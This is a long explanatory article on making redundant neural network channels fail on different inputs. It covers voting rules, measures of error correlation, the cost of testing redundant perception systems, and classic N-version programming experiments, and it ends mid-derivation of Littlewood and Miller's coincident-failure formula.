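# Techniques for making redundant neural networks fail on different inputs

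## What are redundant neural network channels, and why make them different?

Redundancy means giving a system more than one component that can do the same job, so that the job still gets done when one fails. Aircraft, railway signalling and nuclear plants have relied on it for decades. The same idea applies to neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Two or more networks work on the same task, and the system can still act correctly when one is wrong. How much this helps depends on how often the networks are wrong on the same inputs.

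Engineers call a complete path from input to output a channel. A car that must brake for pedestrians might have two channels, pedestrian detectors A and B. Each takes in images, runs a neural network on them and reports whether someone is in the road, and each could do the job alone. *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* (Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, 1999) describes the same layout in the safety systems of nuclear plants, where each channel reads and processes the plant's data separately and can shut the plant down by itself. A version is one of several programs or networks built separately for the same task. The car's two channels might run copies of the same version or two different versions.

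A deep ensemble also contains several networks, but it combines them into one answer. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, 2016) trains five networks by default, each from different random starting weights, and averages their predicted probabilities. The members often share one architecture (the layout of a network's layers and connections) and one set of training data. The astronomical image classifier in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) has members that share both, and it uses the spread among their outputs to measure uncertainty.

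The averaging matters in an emergency. Suppose network A puts the probability of a pedestrian at 0.9 and network B puts it at 0.05. The average is 0.475, and a car that brakes at 0.5 drives on. With separate channels, A's 0.9 remains a detection in its own right, and the car can brake on it. (A whole ensemble can of course serve as one channel among several.)

### Either, both or a majority

The car has to turn the two channels' outputs into one action. In *Diversity and Adjudication*, Boiten (2015) calls this step adjudication and warns that a complicated adjudicator adds its own risk of failure. Common adjudication rules just count how many channels give each output.

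A detector can miss a pedestrian or raise a false alarm when the road is empty. If the car brakes whenever either detector reports someone, it misses a pedestrian only when both detectors do, but it also brakes whenever either one raises a false alarm. If the car brakes only when both detectors report someone, it brakes on an empty road only when both raise a false alarm at the same time, but it fails to brake for a pedestrian if either detector misses them.

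As an invented example, suppose each detector misses 5% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 2% of empty scenes. Assume for now that the detectors' errors are independent.

| Rule | Pedestrians missed | False alarms on empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 5% | 2% |
| Brake if either of two detects | 0.25% | 3.96% |
| Brake only if both detect | 9.75% | 0.04% |
| Brake if at least two of three detect | 0.73% | 0.12% |

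The vote among three beats a single detector on both counts, but it misses more pedestrians than the either-rule and adds the cost of a third detector. Hardware shows the same pattern. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a consultancy's guide to the switches that shut down industrial plants, considers a switch that fails 3.3% of the times it is needed. With two switches, either of which can stop the plant, the failure rate drops to 0.14% and false shutdowns double. If both must agree, the failure rate rises to 6.6% and false shutdowns become more than a thousand times rarer.

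False alarms can be dangerous too. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the example of an airbag that goes off while someone is driving. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for a person who isn't there is nearly as dangerous. So whether the either-rule is the safe choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Engineers write these rules as k-out-of-n, meaning the system succeeds if at least k of its n channels are correct. Salako and Strigini (2013) use the term 1-out-of-N for a system that works as long as one channel does. The value of k depends on the type of error. A system that brakes if either detector reports someone is 1-out-of-2 against misses, since one correct detector is enough, but 2-out-of-2 against false alarms, since both must correctly report no one. In general, as Lundteigen and Rausand show, a system that is k-out-of-n for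 taking a safety action when it is needed is (n − k + 1)-out-of-n for avoiding that action when it is not.

Standards can also make the terminology confusing. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki (2026) point out in *SafeDSE* that a "2-of-2" pair, which runs only while both channels agree, is called 1oo2 in IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems. The standard uses this name because either channel alone can stop the pair.

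Some outputs have no safe default. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes a golf cart that measured distance with both a stereo camera and a lidar, which uses laser light. When the two disagreed, a majority vote could not decide between them, so the designers needed either a third channel or a reason to trust one of the two more. They trusted the lidar and kept the camera as a check, which gives up part of the benefit of having two channels.

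A majority vote can also be wrong. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) imagine a car with five decision modules, four of which classify an object as a harmless plastic bag while one classifies it as a person. The car follows the majority and drives on, and in this example the majority is right. If the four had shared a mistake, the vote would have overruled the only correct module.

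### When channels are wrong together

The table above assumes that the detectors' errors are independent, which is rarely true of real detectors. A coincident error is an input on which two or more channels are wrong at once, and the coincident error rate is the share of such inputs. If two channels' errors are independent, this rate equals the product of their separate error rates. For the two detectors' misses, that is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, the figure in the table. If detector B instead misses exactly the pedestrians that A misses, the either-rule still misses 5% of pedestrians, so adding B does not reduce misses. Real pairs mostly fall between these two cases, and a correlation coefficient measures how strongly their errors are related.

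*Exposure is not manifestation* (2026) reports error counts for two automatic evaluators that checked 720 replies for a certain behaviour, with another automatic judge's labels as the standard. One evaluator was wrong on 66 replies and the other on 197. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 18 replies. Both were wrong on 27, so their errors were only mildly correlated.

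Here too, reducing misses increased false alarms. The better evaluator alone caught 71.6% of the replies that had the behaviour. Flagging a reply if either evaluator did so raised this to 88.0%, but also raised false alarms from 0.4% to 25.3% of the replies without the behaviour. Requiring both evaluators to flag a reply gave no false alarms but caught only 50.7%. The 27 shared errors were all misses, so a voting rule could have caught them only by flagging replies that neither evaluator had flagged.

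Nagao and Machida (2026) measure that limit in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. They ran up to five different object detectors on images from a simulated car and computed coverage, the share of cases in which at least one detector is correct. Coverage rose from 0.806 with one detector to 0.904 with two and 0.956 with five, while the share of cases that every detector got right fell from 0.806 to 0.628. By their analysis, the reliability of any voting rule lies between these two measures, because a vote cannot correct an error that all the detectors share.

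### Why two copies are not enough

The cheapest second channel is a copy of the first. Copies protect against physical faults, because if one computer breaks down, the other carries on. But a trained network normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, showed the same image to a trained digit classifier 10,000 times and got the same result every time. They concluded that comparing two identical networks would reveal only random hardware errors, such as a bit of memory flipped by radiation. If detector A never learned to recognise people under umbrellas because its training images contained hardly any, its copy misses the same person in the same frame.

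The best-known case of such a failure involved conventional software. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, according to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's account of the inquiry. The rocket had two navigation units, one active and one in reserve, with the same hardware and software. According to extracts from the inquiry's report at Universität Bielefeld, the reserve unit stopped working because a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded a limit in the software, and the active unit failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later.

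Physical separation and differences in design guard against different faults. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki illustrate this with a program and a second program that checks it. If the two run on separate processor cores, the checker can catch hardware faults in the first program's core, but if they share a core, it covers only design faults.

A common cause is a single condition that makes several channels fail together. For the car, it could be low sun in a camera that both detectors share, or a labelling mistake in the data both were trained on. It could also be distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a network was trained on and those it receives in use. If both detectors were trained on images of dry streets, the first snowfall will be unfamiliar to both at the same time, however different they are internally.

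### Five ways to make channels differ

One way to make redundant networks fail on different inputs is to train each on separate data, so that a gap or a wrong label in one dataset affects only the network trained on it.

Another is to have separate teams build the channels. This comes from N-version programming, which *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) traces to Chen and Avizienis: several teams write the same program from one specification without working together, and the finished versions vote. (Experiments later found such versions failing together more often than independence would allow.)

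Designers can also vary the architecture or the training method. Many rules fit the same training images equally well, and each architecture or method tends to favour some of them, a tendency called its inductive bias. One detector might rely on the outline of a body and another on the texture of clothing, so a person in a bulky costume would affect them differently.

The fourth approach changes the loss, the number that training minimizes. The loss normally measures only the network's error. A diversity-promoting loss also rewards the network for differing from the other networks. In negative correlation learning, for instance, the networks train together, and the loss rewards each one for outputs that differ from the group's average.

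The channels can also use different sensors, such as a camera for one and lidar or radar for the other. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes the older form of this in aircraft, where instruments based on different physical principles estimate the same speed or altitude.

A designer can use several of these measures at once, but the benefits may not add up. Popov and colleagues raise the possibility that one measure already makes two teams' problems as different as they can be, so that a second measure, just as good on its own, would only add cost. They also warn that if one method generally produces more reliable programs than another, it is not obvious whether to build both versions with the better method or one with each. The same dilemma arises whenever making a network different also makes it less accurate.

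### Difference in design, in outputs and in errors

"Diversity" can mean three things here. Two channels may differ in design, with different data, teams, architectures or sensors. They may differ in outputs, giving different answers or different degrees of confidence. Or they may differ in errors, being wrong on different inputs. Only this last kind of diversity protects the system. Popov and colleagues made a similar distinction for conventional software, calling failure diversity "the actual goal" and everything before it a means to it.

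Networks designed differently can still make the same errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier measurements showing that language models from different companies pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Two of Doran and Reif's digit classifiers, which differed only in the numerical precision of their internal signals, were wrong on 0.42% and 0.49% of the test images. They gave the same wrong digit on 0.21% of the images. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 0.002% of the images, even counting those where they gave different wrong digits.

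Making channels give different outputs is easier than making them fail on different inputs, and it can be mistaken for protection. If detector A reports a pedestrian with confidence 0.99 and B with 0.7, the car brakes either way. If the road is empty and A reports a pedestrian with confidence 0.01 and B with 0.3, the difference doesn't help either. Two classifiers can also both be wrong with different answers, such as 3 and 5 for a handwritten 8. This is better than agreeing on a wrong digit, because the disagreement can raise a warning, but neither channel has the right answer.

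Independence is also of little use by itself. A detector that tosses a coin makes errors that are independent of detector A's. Under the either-rule it would halve the misses, but it would also brake on about half of all empty roads. Conversely, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that strong versions with highly correlated failures can be very reliable together and still gain little from voting. Accuracy and difference in errors therefore need separate measurements.

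The difference in errors depends on both channels, so changing one after the system is in use can also remove it. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that sorts internet traffic into clean sessions and attacks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it now misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test sessions that it had classified correctly before. They warn that retraining a car's camera network could likewise introduce errors in cases where that network had been making up for a weakness of the lidar. The camera channel would be better on average, but the car would have a new coincident error.

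## How is error overlap measured, and how low must it be?

To measure how much two channels' errors overlap, an engineer runs both on the same labelled inputs and marks each answer right or wrong. Every input then falls into one of four groups. For the two automatic evaluators in *Exposure is not manifestation*, which checked 720 replies, the counts are:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 484 | 170 |
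| **A wrong** | 39 | 27 |

Most measures of overlap combine these four counts in some way, and each leaves something out.

### Error correlation

Write 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, so that each channel has a column of ones and zeros. The error correlation, rho, is the Pearson correlation between the two columns. If A's error rate is pA and B's is pB, then

rho = (coincident error rate − pA × pB) ÷ √[pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB)]

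The numerator is the coincident error rate minus the rate expected if errors were independent. The denominator scales this difference to stay between −1 and 1. Both evaluators were wrong on 3.75% of replies, compared with 2.5% expected under independence, so rho is about 0.10.

When both channels have the same error rate p, the bottom line is just p(1 − p), and rearranging gives

coincident error rate = p² + rho × p(1 − p)

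The first term is the rate under independence and the second is what correlation adds. For two channels that are each wrong on 1% of inputs:

| rho | Coincident error rate | Chance that B is wrong when A is | Improvement on one channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% | 100-fold |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 2% | 50-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11% | 9-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 50% | 2-fold |
| 1 | 1% | 100% | none |

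Here, a correlation of 0.01 is enough to double the coincident error rate. At a correlation of 0.5, adding the second channel only halves the error rate.

The third column is probably the easiest way to read rho. When errors are rare, rho is roughly the chance that one sensor is wrong given that another is (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017, *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*). A second, equally accurate channel therefore cannot reduce errors by more than a factor of 1/rho, however good both channels are.

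Better channels therefore need a lower rho. If each channel is wrong once in a million inputs, a rho of 0.01 makes coincident errors about 10,000 times as common as they would be under independence. Berk and colleagues consider three sensors combined by majority vote, each making one dangerous error in ten million hours. A rho of just 0.00001 makes the system's error rate about seven million times higher than under independence. How low rho must be depends on the goal. A rho below about 0.1 is enough for a second channel to cut errors tenfold, but getting nearly the full benefit of independence requires a rho well below p.

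Rho can reach 1 only if both channels have the same error rate. Evaluator B was wrong three times as often as A, so even if B had been wrong on every reply that A got wrong, rho would have been only 0.52. Rho can therefore be middling even when the weaker channel corrects none of the stronger one's errors.

Rho also depends on the test inputs used to measure it. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) searches for situations in which different models' errors become correlated, to help prevent the widespread failures that an attack or data drift can cause. A rho measured on ordinary test data may greatly underestimate the correlation in such situations.

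With three or more channels, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all of them fail at once. For panels of language models that judge other models' answers, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) converts the correlations into an effective ensemble size, the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation rho, n judges are worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × rho) independent ones by the usual formula. At a rho of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7, and no panel, however large, is worth more than two. The formula concerns the average of the judges' errors, so it suits voting better than a system that needs only one correct channel.

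### Kappa, error inconsistency and disagreement

A simpler measure is the share of inputs on which two channels are either both right or both wrong. This is nearly useless for accurate channels, because both are usually right. If two channels are each right 99% of the time, the share is 98% when they are independent and 99% when rho is 0.5, even though coincident errors are fifty times as common in the second case.

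Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure they call error consistency, which they devised to compare people with image classifiers. It is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, applied to right-or-wrong records:

kappa = (observed match − match expected by chance) ÷ (1 − match expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when two channels match as often as chance predicts, positive when they match more often and negative when they match less often. The evaluators matched on 71.0% of replies, against 68.5% expected by chance, so their kappa is 0.08. Geirhos and colleagues prefer kappa to the Pearson correlation because they consider correlation unsuitable for measuring agreement. The two measures are identical whenever the channels have equal error rates, so the choice matters less for redundant channels.

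Kappa shares some of rho's weaknesses. Its possible range depends on the channels' accuracies, and a small test can produce a value well away from zero by chance. Geirhos and colleagues simulated 100,000 experiments with independent observers to see how large these chance values get. They also warn that many publications still use an older, incorrect confidence interval for kappa. Neither kappa nor rho shows whether two wrong channels gave the same wrong answer, which matters if the system votes among more than two possible answers.

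Error inconsistency is the share of inputs on which exactly one of two channels is wrong. For the evaluators it is 209 of 720, or 29%. If both channels have error rate p and their errors have correlation rho, it equals 2p(1 − p)(1 − rho). It therefore rises when correlation falls, but for reasonably accurate channels it also rises when the error rate rises. For example, a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians and one that guesses at random with even odds have an error inconsistency of 50% on pedestrians.

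Plain disagreement is the share of inputs on which two channels give different answers. Measuring it requires no labels. If there are only two possible answers, it equals error inconsistency. If there are more, it also includes inputs on which the channels give different wrong answers. It cannot detect cases where both channels give the same wrong answer, so two detectors that always agree may both be perfect or may both miss the same people.

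Disagreement can also help or hurt. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026), a particle-physics paper, separates disagreement with a correct ensemble from disagreement with a wrong one. If there are two possible answers, a member that disagrees with a correct ensemble is wrong and has been corrected, while a member that disagrees with a wrong ensemble is right and has been overruled. The ensemble beats its average member only if it corrects wrong members more often than it overrules right ones, and distinguishing the two cases requires labels. The designer of a car that brakes when any detector reports a pedestrian wants detectors that catch pedestrians the majority misses.

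### Coverage and certainty

Coverage is the share of inputs on which at least one channel is right, and certainty is the share on which all channels are right. For the two evaluators, coverage is 96% and certainty is 67%.

These are the two limits that Nagao and Machida set on any voting rule. Coverage is the upper one, because of the errors that all channels share. Certainty is the lower one, because any sensible rule keeps an answer that every channel gets right. Between these limits, the result depends on which channel the rule follows when they differ. (The limits don't hold for a rule that computes a new answer. If one channel places a pedestrian two metres too near and another places her two metres too far, both are wrong but their average is right.)

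Object detection complicates the counting, because one image can contain many objects. Nagao and Machida give the example of an image with a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Since neither detector gets the whole image right, image-level coverage and certainty are both zero. The object-level measures they proposed in October 2026 give a coverage of two thirds and a certainty of one third.

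The object-level measures use a list of every real object and every false detection in each image. Coverage is 1 minus the share of items on this list that all detectors got wrong, averaged over the images. Certainty is 1 minus the share that at least one detector got wrong, averaged the same way. Image-level and object-level results can differ greatly. For five detectors on a simulated car, coverage was 0.771 by image and 0.956 by object. Because the object-level measures average over images, a missed pedestrian on an empty street counts for more than one missed in a crowd.

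These measures also combine misses with false alarms, and no simple rule does best on both. A system that brakes when any detector reports a person will miss someone only if every detector does, but it will brake needlessly whenever a single detector raises a false alarm. Coverage is also a flawed target because adding a channel never lowers it, however inaccurate the new channel is.

Nagao and Machida describe the ideal system as one with high coverage and sufficiently low certainty, because they take high certainty to mean that the detectors behave alike. Low certainty seems a poor design goal, since for two channels with a given coverage, certainty can fall only if their combined error rate rises. Low certainty does show that the channels differ, but at the same coverage, higher certainty means fewer disagreements that the vote could resolve wrongly.

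### When correlation falls but coincident errors rise

The coincident error rate depends on p as well as rho, so a change that lowers rho can still raise the coincident error rate if it makes the channels less accurate. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) report a case of this in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test*, although they do not remark on it. When two image classifiers differed in training data, architecture and starting weights, rho was 0.65 instead of 0.73, but average accuracy was 66.3% instead of 72.3%. The formula gives a coincident error rate of about 26% instead of 22%. A published rho is therefore of little use without each channel's error rate, because readers need both to calculate the coincident error rate.

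### How much testing independence would save

For some purposes, halving the errors is enough to justify a second channel. Proving that an automated car is safer than a human driver is much harder, because fatal accidents are so rare that a direct test needs an enormous amount of driving. Redundancy seems to reduce that amount, since two mediocre channels that fail independently rarely fail together, and testing a mediocre channel takes far less driving. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much driving this would save.

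One estimate starts from the 2019 death rate on German roads, which was about four per billion kilometres, or one per 250 million. In its best case, an automated car has to be ten times safer, and perception errors may account for half of the remaining risk. This allows one fatal perception failure per 5 billion kilometres.

A test has to cover more than 5 billion kilometres, because a car that is not safe enough might drive that far without a failure by luck. If a car fails at the highest acceptable rate, p per kilometre, its chance of driving N kilometres without a failure is about e^(−pN). To reduce this chance to 5%, N has to be about 3/p, or 15 billion kilometres. One labelled frame every ten metres would make 1.5 trillion frames. At German minimum wage and five minutes per frame, labelling them would cost more than a trillion euros, about a third of Germany's gross domestic product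 that year.

Suppose the car has two channels and perception fails only if both do. If the channels fail independently, the pair's failure rate is the square of each channel's. Each channel may then fail once in about 71,000 kilometres, since the square of 1/71,000 is about 1 in 5 billion. Testing each channel takes about 261,000 kilometres, at a slightly stricter confidence level because both tests have to be right. The two tests together take 52 million frames, an almost 29,000-fold reduction.

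With a rho of 0.01, most of this advantage disappears. The pair fails at roughly rho times the rate of one channel, so each channel may fail only 100 times as often as the pair.

| What the developer tests | Each channel may fail once in | Labelled frames needed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system directly | – | 1.5 trillion |
| Two channels, rho = 0 | 71,000 km | 52 million |
| Two channels, rho = 0.01 | 50 million km | 37 billion |

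The last figure is 700 times the figure for independent channels, and Gottschalk and colleagues consider it hardly feasible. They say correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature. The correlations in their own network experiments were at least ten times higher.

These figures depend on many assumptions, several of which they call ad hoc: the tenfold safety margin, perception's share of the risk and the ten metres between frames. Under stricter assumptions, the direct test needs 23,000 trillion frames instead of 1.5 trillion. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and requires a test with no failures, which a channel that only just meets its target would almost certainly not pass.

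The result also depends on what counts as one trial. Gottschalk and colleagues use a kilometre, so two channels count as failing together if both fail anywhere within the same kilometre. With each frame as a trial, the same method would have given about 5 million frames instead of 52 million. The number of frames that independence saves therefore depends partly on how long an error lasts, which the calculation does not model.

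Berk and colleagues reached a similar result in 2017 with a different statistical method. Their system takes a majority vote of three identical sensors, and its target is one dangerous error in ten million hours. If the sensors always fail together, each needs 19.2 million hours of driving without an error. This falls to about 5,900 hours at a rho of 0.0001, and to 40 hours if the sensors are independent. The driving also has to match real conditions, so in a region where it snows 5% of the time, nearly a million of the 19.2 million hours would have to be in snow.

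Such calculations have no settled target. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) cites one proposal of a single safety-critical failure per billion hours for the whole car, and another of one per ten million hours for its perception. The stricter the target, the lower rho has to be before the developer can treat the channels as independent.

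### Why a low correlation is hard to prove

The short tests are valid only if rho is low, which must be shown separately. Berk and colleagues suspected that showing this would take more test driving than testing the sensors themselves. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much it would take, and the result is discouraging.

In the most favourable case, where the true rho is zero, a test of N kilometres will measure a rho slightly above or below zero, typically by about 1/√N. Showing with 95% confidence that rho is below a limit r therefore takes about 2.7/r² kilometres. For the pair to perform roughly as independence predicts, r can be no larger than one channel's failure rate, 1 in 71,000. The square of that is 1 in 5 billion, so the test needs about 13.5 billion kilometres, nearly as many as the 15 billion needed to test the whole system directly.

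Reading rho as the chance that B fails when A does makes the reason easier to see. To show that this chance is only about 1 in 71,000, a developer would have to collect some 200,000 of A's failures and find that B was right in nearly all of them. At one failure per 71,000 kilometres, collecting them would again take about 14 billion kilometres.

An ordinary test set can still expose a high correlation between errors. Suppose two classifiers are each wrong on 1% of 10,000 images. If their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on about one image. That number rises to about two at a rho of 0.01 and about fifty at a rho of 0.5. Fifty shared errors would rule out independence, but one or two could easily occur either under independence or at a rho of 0.01.

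Based on the lowest correlation in their experiments, Gottschalk and colleagues expect redundancy to cut the data needed for testing by a factor of ten at most. They do not conclude that redundancy is useless for testing, and they suggest combining it with other methods, such as tests on simulated data.

### Estimating error rates without labels

Because labelling accounts for much of the cost, several groups have tried to learn sensors' error rates from unlabelled recordings. One example is *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information: Does One Need a Reference Truth?* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019). An overview by the same group, *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), explains the idea. Several sensors watch the same area, and at each moment each one either reports an object or does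 not. The method treats the presence of a real object as unknown and looks for the detection rates, false-alarm rates and dependence between sensors that best explain how often each combination of reports occurs.

However, the method gives correct error rates only if its model of the dependence is adequate, as Berk and colleagues say. Three sensors have eight possible combinations of reports, which provide seven independent frequencies. There are already seven unknowns without dependence: three detection rates, three false-alarm rates and the share of moments with an object present. This leaves no data for estimating dependence. More sensors provide more frequencies, but an object that every sensor misses still produces the same reports as an empty road.

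Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, applied such a method to object data from the Waymo dataset of recordings from automated cars. Their estimates could come close to the sensors' reliabilities but were not robust to changes in the method's parameters. This is a serious drawback because a developer without labels has no obvious way to know which parameters to trust.

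A few labelled examples may help measure error overlap. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) presents a method that estimates classifiers' performance from labelled and unlabelled data together. Its estimates improve with more unlabelled data, more classifiers and better classifiers. The paper compares it with a simpler method that treats the average of the classifiers' scores as the truth. The simpler method depends heavily on which classifiers are in the set, and labels don't improve it. A worse problem for redundant channels is that if all of them confidently give the same wrong answer, the simpler method counts that answer as correct.

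A developer can save money by labelling only the inputs on which the channels disagree. This finds many of their separate errors but none of the errors they agree on. To estimate the coincident error rate, the developer also has to label a random sample of the inputs on which the channels agree, and if the channels are good, nearly all of those labels will only confirm that both were right.

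## Why do separately developed versions fail on the same inputs?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from ordinary programs, because engineers built redundant software long before they considered redundant neural networks. Advocates of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the versions vote, expected people who worked separately to make different mistakes. Some also hoped to save money, because each version could be less reliable and would need less testing if the vote corrected most errors. One proposal involved buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

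All of this depended on the versions failing independently, but early experiments did little to check that. In two of them, the experimenters assumed that two versions were right whenever they agreed, so they could not have noticed when both gave the same wrong answer.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson reported the first large test in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write the same Pascal program, part of a simple anti-missile system that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the work with each other.

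Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran the finished programs on a million random inputs and compared their output with that of a reference program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values was wrong. They estimated that a real system would take about twenty years to encounter a million such inputs.

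The programs were good. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and even the worst version failed on less than 1% of inputs. But they often failed together:

| Versions failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

In total, two or more versions failed on 1,255 inputs. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) uses the versions' failure rates to calculate that 127 such inputs would be expected if the versions failed independently, a figure the paper does not give. The observed number is about ten times the expected number and about 100 standard deviations above it.

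Distance between the programmers did little to prevent shared failures. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from California failed on all of them.

Adding a second version would still have reduced failures. Based on the counts in the table, the average single version failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while the average pair failed together on about 13. A two-version system that needed only one correct version would therefore have failed about 54 times less often than a single version. If the failures had been independent, it would have failed almost 2,000 times less often.

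### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision, so they got borderline cases wrong. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by testing whether the angle at one of them was zero. They forgot that the angle is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did.

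The faults that only one programmer made could be much more ordinary, such as typing the wrong index in a list of coordinates.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem were harder for everyone, and the students did name similar parts as the most difficult. Another possibility was that compilers and tests catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions, so shared faults are more likely to survive. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, since the shared faults were subtle and none seemed to come from an ambiguity. Experience did not prevent shared faults either, as the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with others.

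Some versions failed on the same inputs because of different mistakes. The faults could be in unrelated parts of the two programs, which puzzled Knight and Leveson at first. So an input can be difficult for many programs even if each one fails for a different reason.

### The dispute over the experiment

The result angered some proponents of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent it, and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics thought the program was too small, the 200 acceptance tests too few, and the students' way of working too casual for the experiment to count as real N-version programming. They also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six teams produced 82 faults before acceptance and only one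 pair of faults was identical.

The reply is convincing on that last point. A voter compares outputs, so it matters whether versions fail on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. The Los Angeles team had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for the versions to differ. As for quality, the students' programs had an average of 1.6 remaining faults, compared with 1.8 for the Los Angeles programs.

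A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, replicated the experiment with 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Single versions failed on 0.6% of inputs and three-version systems on 0.02%, a 30-fold improvement. In the original experiment, voting among three versions gave roughly an 18-fold improvement.

The critics' main claim was that a stricter development process would have prevented most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson answered that testing this claim required a controlled comparison of development methods, which nobody had made. They agreed that using students was a weakness of all these experiments, including their own. They concluded only that designers should not calculate a system's reliability by assuming that its versions fail independently.

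### Why independent work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how separately developed programs can fail on the same inputs even if the programmers never influence each other. They consider all the programs that a given development process might produce, and define the difficulty function theta(x) as the share of these programs that fail on input x.

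Two programs drawn at random from this collection each fail on a given input x with probability theta(x). Because the two programmers worked separately, these failures are independent, so both programs fail on x with probability theta(x)². The coincident error rate is the average of this square over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs.

The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

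coincident error rate = (mean theta)² + variance of theta

The first term is the rate under independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. So when difficulty varies, separately written programs will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose theta is 0.1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each version then fails on 1% of all inputs. On the difficult tenth, two versions both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so they fail together on 0.1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, that rate would be 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, which is ten times lower. The error correlation, rho, is about 0.09. The programmers share only the problem, but if one version fails, the input must be difficult, which makes a second failure more likely.

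The formula also fits the 1986 counts. The average version failed with probability 0.0007, so if versions failed independently, a pair would have about 0.5 coincident failures per million inputs. The average pair had 13 per million. On this estimate, the variation in difficulty accounts for about 96% of the coincident failures.

Difficult inputs also limit how much extra versions help. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case in which a single version fails on 0.02% of inputs and no input causes more than a tenth of all programs to fail. A majority vote among five versions reduces failures about 100-fold, but the reduction would be more than 100,000-fold if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent.

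If more than half of all programs fail on an input x, adding voters makes a wrong majority on x more likely. This does not happen when one correct version is enough, because the system then fails only if all n versions fail. The probability of that is theta(x)^n, where theta(x) is the proportion of all programs that fail on x. It falls with every added version unless every program fails on x.

These are averages over many possible pairs. A particular pair may never fail together, and Eckhardt and Lee compare this to a fair coin that lands heads twice. A developer who builds only two versions can't tell from the model whether those two will fail together.

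### Making different inputs difficult

The formula assumes that both versions come from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered versions from different processes, each with its own difficulty function. Process A's programs fail on input x with probability thetaA(x) and process B's with probability thetaB(x), so one program from each will both fail with probability thetaA(x) × thetaB(x). Averaging over inputs gives

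coincident error rate = (mean thetaA × mean thetaB) + covariance of thetaA and thetaB

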